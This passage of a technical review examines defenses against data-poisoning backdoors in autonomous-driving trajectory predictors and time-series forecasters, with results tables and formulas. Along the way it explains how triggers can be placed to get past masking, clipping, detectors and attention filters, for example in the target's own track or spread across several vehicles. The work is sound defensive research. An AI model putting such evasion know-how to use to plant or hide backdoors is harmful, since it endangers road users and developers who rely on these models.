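| A random half of the past positions | 0.5 m higher | 0.5 m higher | within 0.1 m |
| Each vehicle other than the target, with 75% probability | about 0.1 m higher | rises to 7.5 m | 0.8 m higher |

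The farther the forecast is from the braking response, the less well the backdoor works. Masking whole vehicles weakened it most. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the forecast was only about 1 m closer to the braking response than an unpoisoned model's forecast, so the attack nearly failed. With 30% poisoned, the model still learned much of the link between the trigger and braking, and the researchers conclude that masking doesn't remove the threat.

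A rough calculation explains the difference. If masking hides each vehicle with 75% probability, the model sees the trigger vehicle in only a quarter of its encounters with poisoned scenes. When 10% of scenes are poisoned, 2.5% of the training input shows both the trigger and the response, and 7.5% shows the response with the trigger hidden. When 30% are poisoned, the trigger is visible in 7.5% of the input. The scenes with a hidden trigger also teach the model to forecast sudden braking in ordinary traffic, so masking could raise a poisoned model's clean error. A developer should compare that error with an unpoisoned model's.

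The conclusion that masking fails rests mostly on the result at a 30% poisoning rate, and an outside attacker is unlikely to control that much data. Masking might be among the more useful defenses at lower rates, especially since it barely reduces an unpoisoned model's accuracy. The researchers give no results for masking at 5%, where the unmasked attack already works. They also tested a trigger that adds a separate vehicle, but hiding the other vehicles does nothing when the trigger is in the target vehicle's own past path, as in the attack with bent lanes.

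### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The last method changes the training algorithm by clipping each scene's gradient to a maximum length and adding noise to mask small but consistent changes to the weights. This should limit how much a few poisoned scenes can change the model.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried this on two predictors and reported the settings that worked best:

| Predictor | tASR before | tASR after | tCA before | tCA after |
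|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 91.11% | 88.52% | 95.30% | 93.33% |
| MMTransformer | 78.55% | 73.98% | 84.21% | 81.62% |

Attack success fell by 2.6 and 4.6 points. The paper also counts the lower tCA as an improvement, because it makes the attack easier to notice. For the developer it is a drawback, because the defended model does noticeably worse on more of the clean scenes. For HiVT, attack success and tCA fell by almost the same amount, so the defense achieves very little.

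In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, gradient clipping with added noise did not make the driving policies safer. Every mission with the trigger still failed, on all three maps and for both responses, although the car sometimes got slightly farther before it crashed. The researchers say this is because the poisoned data produced no unusually large gradients, so clipping had little to remove.

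Clipping may work poorly against this kind of poison even when the gradients are large, because it limits the size of each gradient but not its direction, and the bent-lane attack works by aligning directions. Rare but genuine maneuvers also produce large gradients, so stronger clipping would weaken what the model learns from them too. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues took their range of clipping and noise values from earlier work on other kinds of model, and a search designed for trajectory predictors might find better ones. The new values would have to improve on a loss of 2.6 points by a wide margin before a developer could rely on them.

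## Searching a trained predictor for a trigger and filtering vehicles at run time

A company that buys a trained predictor may not receive its training data, in which case it cannot inspect the data or change the training run. An evaluator can still search the network for an input pattern that forces a wrong forecast, and the vehicle can remove suspicious road users from the predictor's input before each forecast. Researchers developed the search for image classifiers, and it is harder to apply to a model that outputs paths.

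### Trigger inversion on a classifier

Trigger inversion starts from the trained model and works backward to a possible trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, needs only the model and a small set of clean images. The evaluator picks one class, such as "stop sign", and optimizes a single patch that turns every clean image into that class while covering as few pixels as possible. With $m$ for the mask that marks the covered pixels, $\Delta$ for the patch's content and $y_t$ for the chosen class, the search solves

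$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_t,\;f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,\lvert m\rvert$$

The sum shrinks as more of the patched images are classified as $y_t$, and the last term penalizes large patches. The evaluator repeats the search for every class and compares the patch sizes.

A patch usually has to cover a good part of the picture to change a clean classifier's correct answer. A backdoored classifier has a shortcut to the attacker's class, so a small patch is enough to produce that class. Suppose a model with ten classes needs patches of 88, 91, 95, 97, 99, 102, 105, 108 and 110 pixels for nine of them and 21 pixels for the tenth. The median is 98 pixels, and the typical deviation from it, as Neural Cleanse measures it, is about 10 pixels. The tenth class is more than seven typical deviations below the median, and the usual cutoff is two, so Neural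 Cleanse flags it.

### No classes to try and no single winner

A six-second nuScenes forecast consists of twelve positions, or 24 numbers, each of which can take any value, so an evaluator can't check every possible output one by one. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* adapts Neural Cleanse to search for the attacker's output and the patch together. The paper tests this on networks that estimate gaze direction from a photograph.

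The adapted method did worse than guessing. Its AUC, the chance that the method rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.379 over four attacks, where guessing gives 0.5. For one attack the AUC was 0.005, so almost every clean model needed a smaller change than the backdoored ones. Reversing its verdicts wouldn't help, because the AUC for another attack was 0.940.

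Regression also lacks a classifier's last step, which picks the class with the highest score. In a classifier, a few neurons can give the attacker's class the highest score, and picking that class discards what the other neurons contributed. Several defenses look for those few neurons. A regression network adds up the contributions of all the neurons in its last layer, so the backdoor involves all of them.

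Trajectory predictors fall between regression models and classifiers. They predict positions by regression, but they also assign a probability to each of their five or ten paths, and a planner may follow only the most likely one. An evaluator could treat each path's output slot as a class and search for a trigger that makes, say, the fourth path the most likely in every scene. That only makes sense if the fourth path always represents the same maneuver, which training doesn't guarantee. No one has tried this search on a poisoned predictor.

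Searching for a trigger is easier in a trajectory predictor than in an image model, though, because the trigger has fewer numbers to search over. A gaze photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers that a trigger could change, while an added vehicle in nuScenes has four past positions, or eight numbers. If the evaluator assumes that the trigger is a single braking car, four numbers describe it: two for its position relative to the target, one for its starting speed and one for its stopping time. Trying ten values of each gives 10,000 candidates. Testing them all on 100 scenes takes a million forecasts, about as many as 31 passes over the nuScenes training set. Two cars would need 100 million candidates at the same resolution, so this brute-force search works only for simple triggers whose general form the evaluator has guessed.

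### What DRMGuard looks for

The same paper proposes a detector, DRMGuard, that works without choosing a target output. If a backdoor makes the network give one fixed answer whenever the trigger is present, triggered images should all produce nearly the same output. DRMGuard therefore looks for a small change to the images that makes the outputs nearly the same, whatever that output is.

A second network $G$ produces the changed image $x_i'$ from each clean image $x_i$, so the trigger may differ from image to image. Simplified slightly, DRMGuard trains $G$ to minimize

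$$\frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma^2\big(\{f_j(x_i')\}\big)\;+\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_1\;+\;\lambda_2\,r$$

Here $d$ is the number of outputs, two for a gaze direction, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance over the images. The three terms are the variation in the outputs, the size of the change, and a quantity $r$ that describes the inside of the network.

The last layer computes output $j$ from a feature vector $h$ as $w_j\cdot h+b_j$, which equals $\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha_j+b_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the angle between $h$ and the weight vector $w_j$. In the backdoored networks tested, these angles were almost the same for all triggered images but spread out for clean ones. Across four attacks and two datasets, the variance of the angles on triggered images was between 0.02% and 8% of the variance on clean images. The term $r$ is this ratio, so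 the search favors changes that bring the angles closer together.

The length of $h$ was a less reliable sign. For one attack, it varied more than twice as much on triggered images as on clean ones. In that case the angles were close to 90 degrees, where the cosine is nearly zero and the length hardly affects the output.

DRMGuard also limits how much its search can change the pixels that affect the output most. Without this limit, the search hid the eyes. With the eyes hidden, a gaze network gives similar outputs for everyone, whether or not it is backdoored, so the detector flagged all ten clean models. After the search, DRMGuard calls the model backdoored if the average change is smaller than 3% of the total pixel values of the brightest clean image.

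### Results on gaze and head pose

The researchers compared DRMGuard with Neural Cleanse and with FeatureRE, which searches for a trigger through a few neurons. These are the AUCs on one gaze dataset:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | DRMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red square in the corner | 0.270 | 0.730 | 1.000 |
| A generated pattern that differs per photograph | 0.300 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
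| A slight warping of the photograph | 0.940 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| A red square on photographs near the attacker's answer | 0.005 | 0.545 | 1.000 |
| All four | 0.379 | 0.599 | 1.000 |

A perfect AUC means that some cutoff separates backdoored models from clean ones without error, but the 3% cutoff did not. For each attack, DRMGuard caught all ten backdoored models but also flagged one of ten clean ones. With the warping attack on three other datasets, its accuracy was 100%, 85% and 70%. The 70% was on ColumbiaGaze, a gaze dataset, where it missed two backdoored models and flagged four clean ones. Ten models is also a small sample, since a detector that catches only 74% of backdoored models would still catch all ten about 5% of the time.

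The detector's accuracy also depends on its settings. On the first gaze dataset, lowering $\lambda_2$ from 800 to 600 raised the false alarms from one to five out of ten, and the researchers used $\lambda_2=100$ for head pose. Someone judging a single purchased model can't tune the setting on that model, so they would first need to train clean and backdoored models of the same type and calibrate the detector on those.

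To remove a backdoor, DRMGuard retrains the network on clean photographs and on copies that have the recovered trigger but keep the correct answer. The table gives errors in degrees on triggered photographs for the warping attack. A clean model is off by about 2.4 degrees.

| Treatment | Distance from the correct answer | Distance from the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| DRMGuard | 3.3 | 15.4 |
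| Retraining on clean photographs only | 4.3 | 14.0 |
| ANP | 13.1 | 4.9 |
| None | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 16.8 | 6.7 |

Fine-pruning and ANP, the other two defenses adapted from classifiers, remove neurons suspected of carrying the backdoor. Both did far worse than retraining on clean photographs, which doesn't require searching for a trigger.

DRMGuard was also tested against an attacker who knows about the angles and trains the network to keep them spread out. Its accuracy stayed at 95%, and the backdoor became less precise, with its distance from the attacker's answer rising from 1.51 to 5.71 degrees. But this attacker still wanted one fixed answer for every photograph. The paper doesn't test a response that changes with the input, as a braking response does.

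### Would the search find a braking response?

No one has run DRMGuard on a trajectory predictor, so what follows is inference from how the method works. Suppose the attacker's response is for the target vehicle to brake to a halt within two seconds. The table shows how far ahead three targets end up after six seconds:

| Target's speed | Steady driving | Braking response | Steady driving, divided by speed | Braking response, divided by speed |
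|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 30 m | 5 m | 6 s | 1 s |
| 10 m/s | 60 m | 10 m | 6 s | 1 s |
| 15 m/s | 90 m | 15 m | 6 s | 1 s |

Measured in meters, the triggered forecasts are closer to one another than the ordinary ones are, but they are not constant. A search for constant outputs would do better by editing the targets' own past tracks so that every car appears parked, because any predictor, poisoned or not, would then forecast no movement. Forbidding changes to the target's own track would prevent this, but the search would then miss any trigger in that track, as in the bent-lane attack.

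The angles probably wouldn't help either. They and the feature length determine the output, so if triggered forecasts differ from scene to scene, the angles or the length must differ too.

Dividing each distance by the target's speed makes the braking response constant, as the last column shows. But it does the same for steady driving. The search could then stop without changing anything, because the outputs already agree and the smallest possible change is none. It has to look for a consistent change in the forecast instead. Let $z_i$ be the re-expressed forecast for scene $i$, and $z_i'(\tau)$ the forecast after adding a vehicle that drives the track $\tau$. One possible objective is

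$$\min_{\tau}\;\sigma^2\big(\{z_i'(\tau)-z_i\}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\big\lvert\operatorname{mean}\big(z_i'(\tau)-z_i\big)\big\rvert\ge c$$

where $c$ is the smallest change that would matter to a planner. In the table, the braking trigger changes every forecast by −5 seconds of travel, so the variance is zero.

Some tracks would also score well on this objective with a good unpoisoned predictor. If a car stops a few meters in front of the target, the target should brake in every scene. The evaluator therefore has to run the same search on an unpoisoned model of the same type and look for tracks that only the suspect model reacts to.

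The evaluator also doesn't know which re-expression fits. Dividing by speed suits braking but fails when the target is stationary. The right-turn response of Messaoud and colleagues changes the target's sideways movement, also depending on speed, and would need distances measured across the lane. Each additional re-expression requires another search and adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Searching for peaks in the error

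*Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (Li, Kesidis and colleagues, 2021) describes an older defense that doesn't assume constant outputs. The researchers poisoned a network that prices a type of financial option from five numbers, including the volatility and the interest rate. The network quickly approximates the exact price, which a slow numerical method they call the oracle computes.

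Researchers added 2,000 examples priced at 1.5 times the correct value to a pricing network's 200,000 correct training examples. The mispriced examples all came from one small region of the five-dimensional input space, and the researchers surrounded them with 8,000 correctly priced examples to keep the backdoor from spreading. The poisoned network priced 96.5% of new cases in the region at 1.4 to 1.6 times the true value. Its mean squared error on clean data rose by 2.6%, compared with about 30% without the surrounding examples. Because the wrong price was a multiple of the right one, the backdoor's effect varied with the input, much as a braking response varies with speed.

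The defense looks for inputs where the network is most wrong:

1. Start from the 10% of training examples with the largest errors.
2. Move each one, step by step, in the direction that increases the gap between the network and the oracle, until the gap stops growing.
3. Count the training examples close to each peak.

A large error is suspicious when it is surrounded by training examples, but unsurprising far from any training data, where the network had nothing to learn from. The search found 15,847 separate peaks in the error, of which six lay in or near the poisoned region. Those six had between 1,167 and 2,215 training examples nearby, and no other peak had more than 500. The neighbors of the six included 1,823 of the 2,000 mispriced examples and only 24 examples that the attacker hadn't added. Retraining without these neighbors left roughly half as much error in the poisoned region as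 retraining with them.

The recording shows what the target did in the original scene, but once the search moves a car, the target's true future is unknown. The nearest substitute is the output of an unpoisoned predictor, with the search looking for scenes where it differs most from the output of the model being tested. Predictions from clean models also differ from each other, so the evaluator would need several clean models to know how much difference is normal. A traffic simulator could also supply futures, but they would be only as realistic as its simulated drivers.

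Counting neighbors requires the training data, or at least a record of where its examples lie. Without either, Li and colleagues suggest starting the search from random inputs, but they warn that this may miss a small backdoor region unless there are very many starting points. Random starting points can easily cover five input variables. But a nuScenes scene with 20 vehicles has 160 past coordinates, not counting the road map, so the search would have to start from real scenes with one added car.

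### Backdoors in time-series forecasters

Models that forecast traffic flow, weather or electricity load resemble trajectory predictors more closely than gaze networks do, because they also turn a recent history into a sequence of future values. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several interrelated variables. The attacked models used twelve past time steps to forecast the next twelve. The attackers poisoned 3% of the time steps in 30% of the variables, with a trigger four steps long and a response seven steps long.

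On PEMS03, a dataset from road sensors, the poisoned models' average distance from the attacker's pattern was 17.5, compared with 35.6 for clean models. Their error on clean data rose only from 17.3 to 18.2. Across five datasets, poisoning reduced the distance from the pattern by 44% to 84%. Time steps that a clean model predicted badly were the easiest to poison, which fits Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' success with scenes that produce large gradients.

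BackTime adds its response to the last reading before the trigger, so the response's level varies between cases but its shape does not. An evaluator can subtract that reading to get a constant response, much as one would divide a braking distance by speed. Timing can complicate this adjustment. TDBA, another attack on forecasters, encodes the response's start time in the trigger, so the same response can start at different points in the forecast.

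*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack from 12 future steps to 720. The attacker trains the model for the victim, which gives them more control than a data poisoner has and similar control to a company selling a finished model. The attack spreads its trigger over variables that influence the target variable, so no single series carries a long disturbance. At 96 steps, the distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern was 0.336 for a backdoored model and 0.781 for a clean one. At 720 steps the figures were 0.505 and 0.960, so the attack was weaker over the longer horizon but still had an effect. Averaged over 42 combinations of model and dataset, the error on clean data rose by 0.7%.

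Both groups tested whether two anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD, could detect the poisoned data. The detectors learn what normal series look like and flag whatever departs from them. For BackTime, Lin and colleagues report AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65, close to chance. Xiang and colleagues tested the same attack again and found it easier to detect. On ETTm1, an electricity transformer dataset that both groups used, GDN's AUC was 0.54 in Lin and colleagues' test and 0.64 in Xiang and colleagues' test. Lin and colleagues trained the detectors on the clean test set and ran them on poisoned training data, while Xiang and colleagues ran them on poisoned test data. Each group was also evaluating its own new attack and found that attack to be the stealthy one.

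The detectors had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.63 on BadTime. To check that they worked at all, the researchers replaced the trigger with a shift of three standard deviations, and the AUC rose to between 0.63 and 1.00. A detector of this type would probably also miss a trigger in which a car brakes behind the target, because cars often do that in normal traffic.

Xiang and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor from the finished model, using different amounts of trusted data. In their measure, 0% means that the backdoor is intact and 100% that the model misses the attacker's pattern by as much as a clean model does:

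| Dataset | Method | 5% of the training data | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Pruning | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| | Retraining | 52% | 65% | 89% |
| | Pruning, then retraining | 68% | 75% | 96% |
| ETTm1 | Pruning | 28% | 29% | 28% |
| | Retraining | 18% | 29% | 86% |
| | Pruning, then retraining | 54% | 69% | 98% |
| Weather | Pruning | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| | Retraining | 20% | 34% | 95% |
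| | Pruning, then retraining | 21% | 30% | 62% |

Most of the backdoor survived pruning the 90% of channels in one layer that were least active on clean data, probably because the trigger consists of ordinary-looking values that pass through the active channels. Retraining worked well only with half of the original data, which for nuScenes would be about 16,000 trusted examples, enough to consider training a new predictor from scratch. The error on clean data stayed within 0.05 of a clean model's in every case, so it did not show whether the backdoor was gone.

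Defenses made for forecasters are only beginning to appear. Nguyen and colleagues tested a sample filter in 2026, and it brought no net gain. The space-agency competition of the same year asked entrants to recover triggers from forecasters, which is trigger inversion on models that have no output classes. But recovering a trigger known to be present is easier than deciding whether a model contains one.

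### Dropping vehicles with unusually high attention

A vehicle can instead screen each scene as it drives. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors* (2025), the journal article from Messaoud's group, proposes a filter that encodes the past of every road user, computes the target vehicle's attention weight for each one, and removes those with abnormally high weights before the model makes its forecast. The idea is plausible because a trigger vehicle can affect the forecast only if its data reach the target's vector, and a strong effect will often need a large weight.

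According to the article's abstract, the filter neutralizes the triggers at intersections and roundabouts and on multi-lane roads without reducing accuracy on clean data. The abstract gives no success rates before or after filtering, no cutoff for an abnormal weight and no count of vehicles wrongly removed. A developer needs all three to judge the filter, and the last matters most for safety.

Attention weights over a group of vehicles sum to one, so the average weight is 0.5 with two vehicles in view and 0.05 with twenty. A fixed cutoff would therefore remove cars on a quiet road and miss triggers in a crowd. A weight also measures how much a vehicle's vector contributes to the weighted sum, not how much that vehicle changes the forecast. Deleting one vehicle at a time and measuring the change in the forecast is a more direct test, but it requires one extra forecast per vehicle.

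A filter that removes vehicles with high weights can also remove one that the prediction depends on. Suppose the target is following another car in a queue, and the model gives the car ahead a weight of 0.58. In a second scene, it gives a trigger car braking behind the target a weight of 0.52. Any cutoff low enough to remove the trigger car would also remove the car ahead in the first scene, even though the target has to respond to that car's braking. The filter could compare each weight with the one an unpoisoned model gives to a car in the same place, but a developer who had an unpoisoned model could use it for driving instead.

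Even rare filtering mistakes can affect many forecasts. Ten test vehicles that each drive 56 hours a week and forecast ten targets twice a second produce about 40 million forecasts a week. If the filter wrongly removed an important vehicle in 0.1% of them, the mistake would affect about 40,000 forecasts.

The predictor could be run both with and without the filter, with the planner using the more cautious forecast. This would protect against an attack that hides a real danger, but not against one meant to make the automated vehicle brake for an imaginary lane change, because the more cautious forecast would be the one the attacker wants. Any disagreement between the two forecasts would still be worth logging for engineers to examine.

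A trigger spread over several vehicles could get past a filter that checks each vehicle's weight. Two cars that pass the target together might each have a weight of 0.28, which is unremarkable for a car in the next lane. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* argues more broadly that most existing defenses look for a fixed pattern, such as a patch, and don't apply directly to a set of moving vehicles.

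If the backdoor reacts only when both cars pass, removing either one disables it. If the attacker didn't train it to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, one car alone may activate it, so the filter has to remove both. The journal article includes coordinated triggers among its four trigger types, but the abstract doesn't give separate results for them.

The filter can't remove the target vehicle, because that would leave nothing to forecast. So it offers no protection when the trigger is in the target's own past track, as in the attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues. The target's track is also a natural place for a trigger. When Xiang and colleagues ranked variables by their influence on the series under attack, the series itself was usually among the top choices.

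An attacker who knows about the filter could also choose a trigger vehicle that should have a high weight anyway, such as a car braking ahead of the target. The filter would then either keep the trigger or remove the most relevant car in the scene. Messaoud and colleagues found that, at a 10% poisoning rate, a car ahead worked about as well as a car behind when position alone was the trigger.

A crude baseline for any such filter is to ignore every other road user all the time. This defeats every trigger performed by another vehicle. In Jost and colleagues' test on nuScenes, hiding all the surrounding vehicles raised QEANet's minADE_10 by only 0.07 m. A filter that increases the error by more than that on the same test leaves the predictor less accurate than this baseline does. But the average obscures the few scenes in which vehicles interact, so a developer should measure the filter separately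 on interactive scenes, such as queues, merges and left turns across traffic.

Backdoor defenses in general are not often tested on harder cases. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defenses they reviewed had been tried on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images.

### Does randomized smoothing help?

Randomized smoothing makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the results:

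$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

An attack that depends on exact positions should fail on most of the noisy copies of a track. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests this defense with 20 copies on two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT. It adds noise either to the recorded positions or to the underlying steering and acceleration, and the latter keeps the noisy paths drivable. The attacker changes the target's past track by up to 1 m at test time and doesn't poison the training data.

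These are average displacement errors in meters, with noise of about 0.25 m:

| Predictor and data | Smoothing | No attack | Attack of up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | None | 0.12 | 6.34 |
| | Positions | 0.34 | 2.71 |
| | Controls, also during training | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, left turns in a simulator | None | 1.17 | 2.95 |
| | Controls | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, left turns in a simulator | None | 0.47 | 2.06 |
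| | Positions | 0.47 | 2.02 |

Smoothing helped a lot in the first two cases and hardly at all in the third. The paper describes the accuracy on unattacked data as uncompromised, except that smoothing tripled Trajectron++'s error on the roundabout data. Part of this increase may come from averaging forecasts of different maneuvers. If the car leaves the roundabout in the forecasts for some copies and stays on it in others, the average path matches neither maneuver.

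None of this shows that smoothing would stop a planted trigger, and it probably wouldn't stop a hand-designed one. Smoothing adds noise only to the target's own past positions, so it leaves a trigger car behind the target unchanged. Adding noise to every vehicle wouldn't help much. A car that brakes from 10 m/s to a stop in two seconds ends up 10 m short of where it would have been at constant speed, and noise of 0.25 to 1 m wouldn't hide that difference in any of the 20 copies. Messaoud and colleagues also varied their triggers randomly during training, so the model learned to react to imprecise versions.

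Smoothing is better suited to the small path changes used by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, but the published evidence is discouraging there too. When they added random noise to the triggered scenes, their attack's success rate against HiVT fell by only five to eight points, depending on which of their conflicting figures is correct. If the trigger still works on most noisy copies of a scene, the average of the predictions for those copies will still be wrong. Larger noise might stop the trigger from working, but it would reduce ordinary accuracy more.

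Mathematical guarantees don't close this gap because they cover only small changes to the input, and a trigger vehicle that appears behind the target is not a small change. Under suitable conditions, one can prove that the smoothed output stays within a known range for any sufficiently small change. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) and *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pursue such guarantees for people's movements, on the grounds that defenses without them tend to fail against stronger attacks. If a scene already contains the trigger, the same theorem implies that the wrong forecast is stable under small changes.

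A variant that deletes vehicles at random would fit the problem better, though no one has tested it on a poisoned predictor. Suppose the vehicle computes 20 forecasts, keeps each surrounding road user with a probability of 25% in each one, and takes the median position at every time step. The chance that a single trigger car appears in at least half of the forecasts is only about 1.4%, so the median would nearly always come from forecasts without it. If either of two cars can trigger the backdoor, the chance that at least half of the forecasts include one or both of them rises to over a third, and the protection is much weaker.

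The car directly ahead of the target would also be missing from most copies, so the median would tend not to reflect its braking. The developer could exempt this car from deletion, but an attacker could then use it as the trigger.
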